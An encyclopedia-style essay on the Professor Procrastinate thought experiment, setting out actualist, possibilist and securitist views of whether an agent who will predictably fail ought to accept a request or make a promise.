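# Actualism, Possibilism and Whether an Unreliable Agent Should Make Promises

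## What is the case of Professor Procrastinate?

Professor Procrastinate is a thought experiment in moral philosophy about a professor who could do what a student asks of her, but would not do it if she agreed. Philosophers use it to distinguish two views of how a person's future failings affect what she ought to do now. Possibilists hold that the professor ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action she could carry out. Actualists judge each option by what would in fact follow if she took it, so they hold that she ought to decline. A separate literature on the ethics of promising concerns when people may make promises they doubt they will keep. The case belongs to both debates because the professor would be making a promise by accepting the student's request.

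The standard version of the case appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019). A graduate student will soon give a paper as a job talk and asks Professor Procrastinate to review it first. If she agrees and reviews it, the student receives a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student asks someone else, gets mediocre comments and receives a second-rate offer. If she agrees but never reviews it, the student receives no offer. If she were to agree, she would later freely fail to review the paper.

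Philosophers usually rank the three outcomes and leave it there. Numbers make the options easier to compare, so let the outcomes have these values:

| What the professor does | What the student gets | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the review | A first-rate job offer | 100 |
| Declines, and someone else does a mediocre job | A second-rate job offer | 40 |
| Accepts and fails to write the review | No job offer | 0 |

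The figures are arbitrary. Only their order matters if failure is certain, but the differences between them also matter if failure is only likely.

The puzzle requires both that the professor can write the review and that she would not. She has no illness or phobia that stops her. Baker writes in *Knowing Yourself—And Giving Up on Your Own Agency in the Process* that she suffers from "a vice, not a compulsion". Holly Smith, publishing as Holly Goldman, defined the relevant sense of "can" in *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection* (1976). On her definition, a person is able now to do something later if she can now do the first in a chain of acts, each of which would leave her able to do the next, up to the act in question. Goldman can buy a Coke five minutes from now because she can get up from her desk, which would leave her able to walk to the machine, which would leave her able to put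 in a quarter. In this sense Procrastinate can review the paper, because she can say yes, and saying yes would leave her able to sit down and write.

Professor Procrastinate's failure doesn't have to come from laziness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an agent might instead fail through ignorance or clumsiness, though most of the debate has been about flaws of character, where actualists and possibilists disagree most.

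The case grew out of a dispute over whether utilitarianism contradicts itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hector-Neri Castañeda combined two principles in 1968. The first was that someone who ought to do both A and B ought to do A and ought to do B. The second was that someone ought to do an act just when it would bring about a better balance of good over bad than any alternative. If a teacher would do best to open the window and shut the door, the first principle implies that he ought to do each. By the second, each act must then be better than the other, which is impossible. Lars Bergström replied that acts a person can do together are not alternatives to each other. Others suggested assigning each act a time, so that it competes only with what the agent could do at that time. Harold Zellner showed in 1972 that this does not remove the problem. In his example,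 Tom would do best to travel to campus and teach, second best to lend his car to a couple for a date, and worst to travel to campus and skip class, which is what he would do if he went. Travelling to campus is part of Tom's best plan, but it would turn out worse than lending the car. Smith gave the problem its academic setting in 1978, with a student who wants comments on a paper. *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) replaced the student's request with an invitation to review a book. In Baker's account of their version, the book is by a friend of the professor's who thinks clearly but writes unclearly, so other reviewers would miss what is good in it, and the worst result would be no review at all.

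### What a promise is

To promise is to put oneself under an obligation by telling someone that one is doing so. *Promises and Conflicting Obligations* (Owens, 2016) describes this as communicating "the intention of hereby undertaking an obligation". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), this obligation differs from an ordinary moral duty, such as the duty not to hurt people, because it is voluntary and because the person who makes the promise (the promisor) owes performance only to the person she makes it to (the promisee).

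A promise gives the promisee a certain standing. She can refuse it, in which case no promise is made, and she can normally release the promisor. If the promisor fails without an excuse, she has a complaint that a bystander lacks. A forecast gives her no such complaint. A colleague who says that the professor will probably read the paper, and turns out wrong, has made a mistake but broken no obligation. Philosophers disagree about why promises bind. Some, as Scanlon (1998) explains in *Promising*, appeal to a duty to follow the rules of a useful or fair social practice, while others think a broken promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints.

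Promises also normally invite reliance, which means planning on the assumption that the promisor will do what she said. There are exceptions, such as a promise to a dying man who will make no more plans. But in the professor's case, reliance accounts for the gap between 40 and 0. She writes nothing whether she accepts or declines, but the student finds another reader if she declines. If she accepts, the student believes her, and so presumably stops looking and waits.

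Three questions about a promise are easy to confuse: whether an utterance counts as a promise, whether it was permissible to make, and whether the promisor must keep it. Liberman, in *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty*, points out that philosophers have mostly asked why people must keep promises and have paid less attention to when they may make them. On Liberman's view, someone who promises to drive the getaway car for a robbery has made a real promise that she should not have made, though other philosophers, including J. L. Austin and Seana Shiffrin, deny that it is a promise. A promise can also be valid and permissible to make, yet wrong to keep. For example, a candidate who has promised to speak at a rally may meet an injured cyclist on the road whom only she can help, and she ought then to miss the speech.

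The question is whether the professor may promise to write the review. She has not promised yet, nobody doubts that a "yes" would count as a promise, and if she does say yes she ought to write the review. In the opening example of Goldman's 1976 paper, by contrast, the promise already exists. A "confirmed procrastinator" has promised her students a list of paper topics for Wednesday and arrives without one. By Wednesday she cannot produce the list, so if "ought" implies "can", it is no longer true that she ought to. Goldman answers that on Tuesday night she still could have prepared it, and that she did wrong by violating the obligation she had then. This settles when a promisor went wrong in not keeping her word, but not whether a confirmed procrastinator should have promised the list in the first place.

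Liberman uses "permissible" to mean permissible as a promise, which is not always the same as the best thing to do overall. If a contract killer comes to the door asking for the neighbour, and will leave only if the householder promises to call when the neighbour gets home, she should promise and not call. Her promise is deceptive and therefore defective as a promise, but making it is still right. Actualists and possibilists argue about what an agent ought to do overall. Writers in the two literatures can therefore judge the same "yes" differently without contradicting each other.

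### Objective and subjective obligation

"Ought" can also refer to either an objective or a subjective obligation. An agent's objective obligation depends on all the relevant facts, including those she does not know, while her subjective obligation depends on her evidence. Goldman illustrates the difference with a doctor who gives penicillin to a patient with pneumonia and an undetected allergy to the drug. The doctor does what is subjectively right but objectively wrong.

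Two more of Goldman's examples apply the distinction to unreliable people. In one, she wonders whether to volunteer to run her department's placement service, which finds jobs for graduate students. She would do it superbly if she worked hard, but she is very lazy and would in fact shirk, leaving most of the students without jobs. If she didn't volunteer, a competent colleague would take the post. In the other, she is choosing a birthday present for her sister, who would like a record better than a book. If she bought the record, she would grow so fond of it on getting home that she would keep it, and she would have no money left for anything else. Goldman, an actualist, considers both volunteering and buying the record objectively wrong. Volunteering is also subjectively wrong, because she is in a position to know that she is lazy, but buying the record might be subjectively right, since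 she may have no way of foreseeing that she would keep it.

Procrastinate resembles the lazy volunteer. In Baker's version, the professor knows that the review will never get written. Baker stipulates this so that the objective and subjective "ought" agree. Most of the literature works with objective obligation and assumes that there is a plain fact about what the agent would do. A real promisor does not know that fact and has to judge from her record with earlier reviews, her calendar, and how firm her resolve feels that morning. The subjective question of what she ought to do given her evidence is therefore usually the more pressing one for the ethics of promising. For example, a professor who is about to miss her first deadline has no reason that she could know of to turn the student away.

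Goldman separates the question of which act is best from the question of whether the agent deserves praise or blame, so neither kind of obligation is a judgment of the agent's character. Telling Procrastinate to decline does not excuse the habit that prompted the advice.

### Promise, hedge or decline

Discussions of the case mostly treat accepting as an act like any other, with good or bad results for the student. The problem can arise without a promise. PhilPapers' *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, an overview from the online philosophy index, defines such cases by three features: the agent could do a thing well, do it badly or not do it; doing it well would be best, not doing it second best and doing it badly worst; and she would in fact do it badly. Its example is a man named Gifre with a bag of cookies. He would do best to eat one and stop, second best to eat none, and worst to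 eat the whole bag, which would make him ill but let nobody down. If he started, he would eat the whole bag.

Professor Procrastinate will not write the review whether she accepts or declines. Not writing it is a fault only if she has accepted, because she then breaks her word to the student. Suppose she accepts and, by luck, a colleague hears about the missing review the night before the talk and quickly writes some mediocre comments, so the student still gets the second-rate offer. The outcome is worth 40, the same as if she had declined. The student still has a grievance against her, at least on any view that does not make the wrong depend on an actual loss.

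The 0 in the table therefore covers the student's career but not the broken promise. One could lower the figure to include it, and Goldman says that her principles are compatible with counting promise-keeping as valuable in itself. But then a big enough benefit to anyone could make up for the broken promise. The professor has an obligation to this student, and benefiting some other student would not fulfill it.

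Treating acceptance as a promise also adds a third option, hedging, to the usual yes or no. Someone who doubts her own reliability can weaken or qualify her commitment to allow for possible failure. Liberman considers several ways of doing this. The professor might promise only to try, or promise on a condition, such as her own deadlines not moving. Or she might promise outright and tell the student how often she has neglected such tasks.

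A hedge such as "I'll try" has no fixed value in the table, because its result depends on how the student responds. A student who takes it for a yes will wait for a review that never comes and end up with 0. A student who takes it as a warning can also ask a second reader, which secures 40 and leaves 100 possible if the professor writes the review.

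## If the agent will fail, should it accept or decline?

Possibilists and actualists agree on what Professor Procrastinate can do and what she would do if she accepted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they disagree about which of the things she can do should count as options when she works out what she ought to do now.

### The possibilist case for accepting

On the standard definition of possibilism, an agent ought to do something at a given time if and only if she can do it then and it belongs to the best set of acts she can perform from that time until the last moment she can act. Possibilists therefore rank whole courses of action first, then judge a single act, such as saying yes, by whether it belongs to the best one.

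To apply this to the professor, suppose that nothing else in her life depends on her answer. Of her three options, accepting and writing the review is worth 100, declining is worth 40, and accepting without writing it is worth 0. She can take the best option, so she ought to accept and write the review. Accepting is part of doing that, so she ought to accept.

The last step uses the first principle in Castañeda's argument against utilitarianism, that someone who ought to do both A and B ought to do each. Philosophers call this "ought distributes through conjunction", and it is hard to deny in ordinary cases. If a nurse ought to wash her hands and change a dressing, she ought to wash her hands. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, point out that the principle follows from a broader one, that someone who ought to do something ought to do whatever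 it entails, because doing both A and B entails doing A.

The argument includes no premise about what the professor would do after saying yes. In the 1996 book chapter *Actualism and possibilism*, Zimmerman describes a reviewer named Rick who would miss his deadline, perhaps because he is lazy or has taken on many other tasks. For a possibilist, the cause makes no difference as long as Rick could still finish on time.

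Cohen and Timmerman regard possibilism as the most straightforward way to understand the idea that people ought to bring about the best outcome they can. It also applies the same standard to lazy and diligent people. If a diligent colleague ought to take on the paper, so should the professor, since she could do it equally well.

### What would happen if she said yes

The main objection to possibilism is that acting on it could bring about the worst available outcome. If the professor accepted, as possibilists think she ought to, the student would get no job offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case with higher stakes, in which the professor would not write the review whatever she intended today, and the student would commit suicide if left without any offer. Possibilists must still hold that she ought to accept, because accepting and writing the review is the best course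 she could carry out, however bad it would be to accept and not write.

Woodard, in *What's wrong with possibilism* (2009), gives possibilists what he considers a good reply. In his example, Smith must decide whether to agree to help at a charity event, where he could help but would not. In the high-stakes version, his absence would destroy the charity. A possibilist can say that Smith's absence matters a great deal because it is a wrong, since he ought to have accepted and helped. On this reply, it doesn't follow that his future absence bears on whether he ought to accept. Woodard agrees that we can't tell from such a fact alone which question it bears on, so he tests the reply against two parallel cases.

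In one case, only Smith's own interests are at stake. It would be best for him to buy a plane ticket and board the plane, but if he bought the ticket, he would not board. Woodard finds it hard to believe that Smith's failure to board would be irrelevant to whether he ought, for his own sake, to buy the ticket. If it is relevant, possibilists need to explain why the same kind of fact stops being relevant when someone else's interests are at stake.

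Zimmerman replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that possibilists treat the two kinds of case alike because what matters in both is what the agent can control. Smith has as much control over boarding the plane when a friend would be deeply disappointed by his failure to fly as he had when only his own money was at risk, so he ought to buy the ticket and board in either case. This view is consistent, but it requires accepting that Smith ought to buy a ticket he will waste. The encyclopedia describes intuitions about such cases as mixed. Baker sides with Woodard, citing how people ordinarily manage themselves. Someone who often overeats shouldn't keep junk food in the house, even if it would be better still to keep some for visiting friends and show self-control.

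In Woodard's other parallel, a different person makes the later choice. Rule consequentialists, who judge acts by the set of rules that would have the best results, often hold that Smith should do his part even when other people won't do theirs. But the leading versions of their theory make exceptions to prevent disasters, while possibilists make no such exception when the failure would be the agent's own.

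Woodard traces the trouble to the kind of reason that possibilists rely on. Most reasons for an act concern what it would lead to or what it is like in itself. Smith's supposed reason to accept is that accepting is part of a good pattern, and he has this reason whether or not he will complete the pattern. One could believe in both kinds of reason and hold that the ordinary kind outweighs the other when the stakes are high. But possibilists give no weight to an act's effects on the agent's own later conduct. Woodard calls this "gratuitously extreme", and the extremeness is evident in cases like Smith's, where the agent won't turn up.

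A different objection concerns advice. Suppose the professor asks a friend who knows her well whether to accept. The friend should surely tell her to decline, and if that is the right advice, it seems that the professor ought to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, denied that this follows. On his view, the friend ought to do the best she can, and since nothing she says will get the review written, the best she can do is get the professor to say no. She therefore ought to tell the professor to decline, although the advice is false. Feldman compared this case to that of a child who always does the opposite of what people tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right, even though he ought to turn right.

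Feldman is right that useful advice can be false, but the child's case is a poor analogy for the professor's. Advice to the child works only because he reacts perversely to it, and it would fail if he understood the plan. The professor's friend can explain her full reasoning, which is that the review will never arrive and the student will have turned to nobody else, and the professor can agree with all of it. The professor may also ask herself what to do, and she can't answer by knowingly telling herself something false.

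### Conditional obligation

Possibilists have a better way to make sense of the friend's advice. They distinguish what an agent ought to do without qualification from what she ought to do given that she will not do the best she could. The second is a conditional obligation. To find the professor's conditional obligation, we exclude every course of action on which she writes the review. That leaves declining, worth 40, and accepting without writing, worth 0, so she ought to decline given that she will not write the review. She still ought, without qualification, to accept and write it. The friend's advice is true if the friend and the professor both understand it to include the words "given that you won't write it".

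Possibilists reject the inference from "the professor ought to decline given that she will not write the review" and "she will not write it" to "she ought to decline". Baker quotes an example from the philosopher Lloyd Humberstone in which a man is about to stab the person next to him out of irritation and is choosing a knife. Given that he is going to stab his neighbour, he ought to use the shorter knife. Nobody would conclude that he ought to stab his neighbour with it, because he is free not to stab him at all.

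Humberstone was responding to an earlier example from Jackson and Pargetter, which Baker also quotes. Given that someone will drink too much tonight, he ought to arrange for a taxi. If a possibilist never infers an unconditional obligation from this conditional one, the drinker has no reason to ask himself whether he will drink too much, which Jackson and Pargetter consider absurd.

The conditional obligation in one example is to stab someone with a short knife, which is a grave wrong. In the other, it is to order a taxi, which is harmless and leaves the drinker free to stay sober. Declining the student's request is harmless in itself, like ordering the taxi, at least if the professor has no earlier duty to this student, but it rules out the best course, like the stabbing. Since declining would not itself be a grave wrong, it is much easier to accept that the professor simply ought to decline.

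Michael McKinsey extended the idea of a fallback in 1979 by ranking obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his theory with Ben, who has three buttons. Pressing none kills nobody, and pressing the first, second or third kills one, two or three people respectively. On McKinsey's theory, if Ben presses the third, he violates a primary obligation to press nothing, a secondary one to press the first and a tertiary one to press the second. If he presses the second, he violates only the first two obligations. Similarly, the professor violates a primary and a secondary obligation if she accepts and writes nothing, but only the primary one if she declines.

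So a possibilist can say that declining is much better than accepting and failing, but not that the professor ought, without qualification, to decline. Cohen and Timmerman think conditional obligations make possibilism easier to accept but leave it in tension with the idea that people should act in ways that would bring about the best outcome.

### The actualist case for declining

Actualists hold that an agent ought to do something at a given time if and only if she can do it then and what would happen if she did it is better than what would happen if she did anything else she could do then. If the professor accepted, she would not write the review, and the result would be worth 0. If she declined, the student would find another reader, and the result would be worth 40. So she ought to decline. The outcome worth 100 doesn't affect the comparison because neither answer would lead to it.

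This doesn't excuse her from writing the review once she has accepted. An actualist holds that she ought then to write it, even if she won't, because writing it leads to 100 and not writing it leads to 0. Cohen and Timmerman make a similar point about a wedding guest who has already arrived and will freely choose to get drunk. Actualists and possibilists agree that she ought to stay sober. An actualist can use a promisor's tendency to break her word as a reason against promising, but not as an excuse for breaking the promise.

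The definition produces conflicting obligations when it covers sequences of acts as well as single acts. The professor can also accept and write the review, and the outcome if she did so would be worth 100. The definition therefore implies both that she ought to accept and write the review and that she ought to decline, but she can't do both.

Goldman noticed this problem in 1976 and illustrated it with a teacher named Jones. Jones would do best to go to the office, attend a faculty meeting and vote for a language requirement. But if she went to the office, she would talk to a student and discourage him from seeking psychiatric help, which would be the worst outcome. Staying home to write her lecture notes would be second best. The simple definition implies both that she ought to stay home and that she ought to go to the office, attend and vote.

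Goldman's solution was to assess acts one step at a time. Jones ought first to do whichever act open to her now has the best sequel, given what she would go on to do. That act is staying home. She ought then to do whichever act that could follow staying home has the best sequel, and so on. So she ought to stay home, then do research for her lectures, then write the notes. Voting is not among these acts, because she could vote only by going to the office. By the same method, the professor ought to decline and then do whatever is best with the time she has saved. She has no obligation to accept and write the review.

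Jackson and Pargetter kept both of the professor's obligations by holding that what someone ought to do always depends on a set of options. If the options are accepting and declining, the professor ought to decline, since accepting would lead to nothing good. If the options are accepting and writing, accepting and not writing, and declining, she ought to accept and write. In *How to Be an Actualist and Blame People*, Timmerman and Swenson (2019) describe these as answers to different questions: whether she ought to accept, which depends on what she would do if she accepted and if she didn't, and what she ought to do, which depends on all the fully described courses of action open to her.

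On this version, the professor ought to accept and write the review, yet she ought not to accept. Jackson and Pargetter therefore give up the principle that "ought" distributes through conjunction. In another case, a nurse ought to wash her hands and change a dressing, but if she washed her hands, she would then wander off and leave the patient worse off than if she had never started. On their theory, she ought to do both but ought not to wash her hands.

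The professor's obligations also conflict, since she can't both decline and accept. Jackson and Pargetter insist that an ethical theory should never make it impossible for people to do everything they ought, and they argue that theirs doesn't. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they point out that the professor ought to decline only because she would not write the review if she accepted. If she did accept and write it, that reason would be false, and she would have had no obligation to decline. So she can accept and write the review, which would leave no obligation unfulfilled. If she declines, she fulfils one obligation and violates the other.

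Baker objects that people don't use "ought" in this way. He borrows the example of a tennis player, whom he names Bob, who has just lost a match and is so angry that he would attack his opponent if he went over to shake hands. One guru tells Bob to walk away, and another tells him to shake hands without violence. On Jackson and Pargetter's theory, both gurus are right and they aren't disagreeing, because each has a different set of options in mind. To Baker, they plainly sound as if they disagree. He adds that the theory doesn't settle what Bob has most reason to do.

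In 2014, Jackson responded to a related worry by arguing that an agent can act at any moment only on the verdict about her immediate choice, so she should follow that verdict. Timmerman and Swenson find this answer unsatisfactory because an agent who follows that verdict will violate her other obligation whenever the two conflict. On Jackson's view, as on Goldman's, the professor should in practice decline, but Jackson's view also implies that by declining she fails to do something she ought to have done.

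### Getting out of duties by being unreliable

Many possibilists think that actualism lets people off too easily. On Goldman's version, the professor escapes the obligation to accept simply because she is the kind of person who wouldn't do the work. If she were more conscientious, she would have to accept. Timmerman and Swenson give the example of Gabi, who has $500. If she keeps the money until tomorrow, she will be able to save three lives with it, but she would buy herself a tablet instead. Knowing this, and wanting to avoid doing anything wrong, she buys the tablet today. An actualist has to say that buying it today is permissible and buying it tomorrow would be wrong, even though either way Gabi ends up with a tablet and three people die.

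Actualists reply that ignoring what people would do is worse. Accepting is part of both the best and the worst things the professor could do, and if she accepted, she would do the worst. Jackson and Pargetter can add that she doesn't escape her duty, because she still ought to accept and write the review. This won't satisfy a possibilist, who wants to conclude from this that she ought to accept. The possibilist's complaint is strongest if the professor would fail only because she would accept with no intention of writing. Securitists agree with possibilists about that case, because she could ensure now that she writes the review by deciding to write it. Hybrid theorists try to combine actualism and possibilism.

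The other standard objection is that actualism can require people to do wrong when they could easily avoid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a murderer who could refrain from killing anyone today or tomorrow. If he killed one person today, he would kill nobody tomorrow, but if he killed nobody today, he would kill ten people tomorrow. An actualist concludes that he ought to kill someone today. Jackson and Pargetter can at least say that this would violate his obligation to kill nobody on either day, but Goldman's 1976 version of actualism contains no such obligation.

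High stakes count heavily against possibilism, but they can count against actualism too. Baker adapts an example about Sarah, who is in the control room of a power plant during an emergency. She could save everyone by holding down a lever, but there is a spider on it. Her fear of spiders doesn't take away her freedom to hold the lever down, but if she tried, she would give up and run, and everyone would die. If she pressed the alarm and ran at once, half the people in the plant would survive. Actualists think she ought to press the alarm. Baker objects that Sarah can't justify letting half her co-workers die by saying that she would otherwise have chosen to let all of them die.

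The actualist's advice is easier to accept in the professor's case than in these examples. Killing someone is wrong, and so is leaving people to die when one could save them, but it is normally permissible to decline a request from a student to whom one has promised nothing. The case would be different if the professor had already agreed. In the wedding example that Cohen and Timmerman use, Alice and her former partner have promised to attend each other's weddings. Alice would drink too much if she went, so an actualist has to tell her to break her promise, which counts against the view. But someone who hasn't yet made a promise can follow the actualist's advice without breaking her word.

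### Possibilism and precautions

Timmerman and Swenson argue that possibilism also excuses unreliable people, though in different situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their argument with the example of Apathetic Andy. Tomorrow Andy could give his spare money to charity. He will do so only if he spends tonight reading Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues that people in rich countries should give far more to the poor. Andy finds philosophy tedious and would rather play video games. If he plays, he will spend the money on more games.

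Andy could play video games tonight and donate tomorrow. That would be as good as reading Singer tonight and donating tomorrow, and nothing else he could do would be better. A possibilist must therefore say that he may play video games, even though, if he does, he will keep his money and become a little more selfish. An actualist says that he ought to read Singer, because reading would lead him to donate.

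In Timmerman and Swenson's own version, the man is called Larry, his $500 would save three lives, and his playing would give his opponents a tiny amount of pleasure. That pleasure makes playing and then donating the best course, so possibilists have to say that Larry ought to play. But he still seems blameworthy for not reading. A possibilist might reply that he will be to blame tomorrow, when he keeps the money. However, if he surprises himself and donates, this reply implies that he is never to blame for having played video games when he believed that three lives depended on his reading.

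The argument applies to people who are bad at keeping commitments. Suppose the professor would write the review if she asked a colleague to call her every evening until it was finished. Both would find the calls annoying. The best course she could carry out is to accept and write the review without the calls. Possibilism therefore implies that she has no unconditional duty to arrange them, and even that she ought not to. Actualism implies that she ought to accept and arrange the calls, since she would then finish the review with only minor annoyance to them both. Actualists can therefore consider what would make an unreliable agent succeed, rather than treating her failure as fixed.

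### Blame

Actualists still have to explain what is wrong with someone like Gabi. Timmerman and Swenson start from a principle that most people would accept: if an act is permissible on the agent's evidence, and she does it for the right reasons and no wrong ones, she is not blameworthy for it. Gabi bought the tablet today to avoid doing wrong tomorrow. In a worse case, Tammy tortures a cat for five minutes because she knows that if she let it go, she would catch it again and torture it for ten. If actualists are right about what Gabi and Tammy ought to do, neither seems blameworthy.

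Timmerman and Swenson offer actualists two ways to avoid this problem. One is to adopt Jackson and Pargetter's version of actualism, on which Tammy also has an obligation not to torture the cat at all. She violates that obligation, so the principle no longer implies that she is blameless. But actualists would then blame people for much the same reasons as possibilists do, and would face the same difficulty about Larry.

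The other response is to trace blame back to earlier choices. Suppose Daisy has promised to go to a relative's birthday party but would rather play golf. On Friday she takes a drug that makes her forget the promise, and on Saturday she plays golf without guilt. Many philosophers think she is to blame for missing the party because she was to blame for taking the drug. Similarly, if Gabi became selfish through years of selfish choices, she can be to blame for buying the tablet today even though buying it is permissible. Timmerman and Swenson conclude that she is not to blame if she was never responsible for her selfishness. They admit that this remains somewhat counterintuitive.

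On the tracing account, a professor who has let herself become unreliable can be right to decline and still be to blame when the student has to settle for mediocre comments. This makes the possibilists' complaint more precise. They were right that her habit does not clear her of responsibility, but it doesn't follow that she should act as if she didn't have the habit.

### An agent asked to commit

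Baker thinks that both sides' objections succeed because ordinary moral thinking contains principles that can't all be true. One is that if your own failings will lead you to do wrong in a situation, you have decisive reason to avoid it. Another is that whatever you have decisive moral reason to do is morally justified. A third is that you can't justify an otherwise wrong act by pointing out that you would freely have done something worse. Actualists keep the first and reject the third, while possibilists do the reverse. Finding another absurd consequence of the opposing view therefore does little to settle the debate.

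Baker's conflict is acute for Bob, because walking away from his opponent is rude, and for Sarah, because running means leaving people to die. It is much milder for someone deciding whether to make a promise. Declining is not wrong in itself, so she doesn't need to justify it by the worse thing she would have done. The actualist therefore has the better answer in her case. If the professor is certain to fail and another reader is available, she should decline before the student stops looking for one.

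Whether the professor should decline depends as much on whether another reader is available as on whether she is certain to fail. If nobody else could comment on the paper, declining would also leave the student with no offer, so both outcomes would be worth 0. An actualist who counts only those outcomes would have no reason to prefer either answer, and the case for declining would have to rest on the wrong of breaking a promise. If the professor is merely likely to fail, she also has to weigh her chance of producing the outcome worth 100. *Probabilism* (2023) questions whether there are facts in advance about what people would freely do.

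Possibilists are right that the professor should see her failure as her own choice, unlike an illness or a cancelled train. She could write the review, and the student would be better off if she did. It would therefore be false to tell the student "I can't do it", but she can truthfully say "I wouldn't get it done", which leaves the student free to ask why not.

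## Does it matter whether the agent can now make sure of success?

Professor Procrastinate could write the review, but perhaps nothing she can intend today would get it written. Securitists count a course of action as one of her options only if she can make sure of it by what she intends now. They therefore agree with possibilists about procrastinators who can now make sure of following through, and with actualists about those who can't.

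### Two senses of ability

Securitism developed from Goldman's revision of her account of "can". Her 1976 definition required only that each step leave the agent able to take the next, as with the walk to the Coke machine. In 1978 she decided that this was the wrong sense of "can" for determining what people ought to do. Some agents would abandon a course of action halfway whatever they intended at the start, and Goldman argued that they "could not make practical use of" an instruction to complete it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). She proposed a stricter sense, in which an agent can do something later if and only if she would do it if she now wanted to.

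Suppose the professor says yes today, sincerely wanting to write the review, but next week plays chess instead. She can write it in the 1976 sense, because next week she could sit down and start, but not in the 1978 sense, because her wanting today to write it doesn't lead her to write it.

Actualists and possibilists can accept both descriptions of her but disagree about which one determines her options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, possibilists and the actualists Jackson and Pargetter use the step-by-step sense, while most other actualists use the stricter sense or something close to it. Some philosophers object that people don't directly control what they want, so later versions of the stricter sense refer to what an agent intends.

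### The driver in the tunnel

Goldman also changed her mind about which facts to take as given. In her 1978 example, a driver is stuck in a tunnel behind a slow truck. It is illegal to change lanes there, but she is about to do so, and without accelerating. These are the things she could do at that moment, from best to worst:

| What the driver does | Result |
|---|---|
| Stays in her lane and doesn't accelerate | No disruption |
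| Changes lanes and accelerates | Some disruption to traffic |
| Changes lanes and doesn't accelerate | More disruption to traffic |
| Stays in her lane and accelerates | She hits the truck |

If we take it as given that she is changing lanes, it seems she ought to accelerate, because that would disrupt traffic less. If we take it as given that she isn't accelerating, it seems she ought to stay in her lane. But if she accelerated and stayed in her lane, she would hit the truck.

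Goldman concluded that we shouldn't take as given anything the agent is freely doing at the moment we are assessing. The driver controls both the wheel and the pedal, so we should compare the combinations of steering and acceleration available to her. On this view, she ought to stay in her lane and not accelerate.

Cohen and Timmerman (2016), in *Actualism Has Control Issues*, argue that control matters for later acts too. Their example is a sadistic doctor, Suzy, whose patient will die unless she gives him two injections of the same drug. Two shots of one drug would cure him completely, and two of another would cure him partially, giving him half as many years. Suzy is going to give him nothing. If she gave the first shot of the complete cure, she would withhold the second, but if she started the partial cure, she would finish it. An actualist says that she ought to start the partial cure.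 The actualist disregards the fact that Suzy is not going to give a first shot, since she could give one, but takes as given that she would withhold the second shot of the complete cure, though she could give that too. Cohen and Timmerman see no moral reason to treat these two facts differently if she has the same control over both shots.

An actualist could answer that people have less control over their later acts than over what they are about to do, because they may change their minds. Even if that is true, it justifies taking later acts as given only when the agent can't settle them now. If Suzy could ensure both shots of the complete cure by deciding on them now, the actualist would have no reason left to recommend the partial cure.

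### Securitism

Douglas Portmore turned these ideas into the best-known version of securitism. On his view, roughly, an agent should list every course of action that would come about if she now formed some intention, choose the best one and start on it. She should leave out any course that would depend on a later choice that no present intention would bring about. In *What Are Our Options?*, Portmore argues that an agent's options are the acts "scrupulously securable" for her at the time.

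"Scrupulously" refers to the attitudes an agent would need. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man could make sure at two o'clock that he will eat a healthy dinner rather than pizza, but only by forming the irrational belief that his life depends on it. Since he ought not to hold that belief, the healthy dinner isn't yet one of his options.

In full, a course of action is scrupulously securable for an agent if and only if some intention and some set of background attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, meet three conditions:

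1. If she now had that intention and those attitudes, she would carry out the course of action.
2. She has the capacity to have them now or at the very next moment.
3. She would have those attitudes if she knew all the facts that give her reasons and responded to them exactly as they require. If the intention is to do something other than the course of action itself, she would have that intention too.

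The intention can differ from the course of action because people often achieve things they can't yet plan in detail. A new doctoral student can't intend to write about an idea she hasn't yet come across, but she may still earn the degree if she now intends to enrol and work hard.

Securitism says that an agent may do something if and only if at least one of the best complete courses of action she can secure includes it. This has the same form as possibilism. Vessel (2015), in *Against Securitism, the New Breed of Actualism in Consequentialist Thought*, reports that Portmore suggested classing securitism as a kind of possibilism with a new account of which courses are available. Vessel disagrees and calls it a kind of actualism. Timmerman and Swenson also call it a kind of actualism, and say that the most popular forms of actualism now include a condition about control.

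### Two kinds of procrastinator

The original story leaves open why the professor would fail after saying yes. Suppose first that she is weak-willed. Whatever she intends today, she will put off the review next week until it is too late. She can secure only declining, which is worth 40, or accepting without writing, which is worth 0, so a securitist tells her to decline.

Now suppose that if she accepted, she would do so in bad faith, as part of a decision to harm the student with a false promise. She could instead decide to accept and write the review, and if she did, she would write it. The outcome worth 100 is therefore securable, so a securitist would say that she ought to accept and write the review. Goldman's 1976 version of actualism implies that she ought to decline, because if she accepted, she would not write the review.

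The bad-faith professor resembles the driver in the tunnel. She would be making her malicious decision at the moment of accepting, so we can't treat it as fixed when we ask whether she should accept. Assessing her decisions instead of her words doesn't help an actualist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it may be true both that if she decided to accept, she would decide to accept and not write, and that if she decided to accept and write, she would do both.

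Even in this case, Goldman's 1978 view supports the advice to decline, as a secondary obligation. The professor's primary obligation is to accept and write. Her secondary obligation, which takes her actual character as given, is to decline. If she isn't going to drop her plan to deceive the student, it is better for her to decline than to violate both obligations by accepting and not writing.

It is unclear whether the weak-willed professor can sincerely intend to write the review if she knows that she won't. Vessel thinks it unlikely that she can, and suggests that securitism may rely on a notion of intention that is inadequate for its purposes. Portmore had suggested in his 2011 book, *Commonsense Consequentialism*, that she can if she is irrational enough. A professor who knows herself less well could easily form the intention but would still fail to write the review.

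### What to take as given

Portmore extended this approach in *Opting for the Best* (2019), where he asks whether we should take as given an agent's present beliefs, desires and intentions, and her predictable future misbehaviour. He argues that the answers solve several puzzles about what people ought to do, including some unrelated to procrastination.

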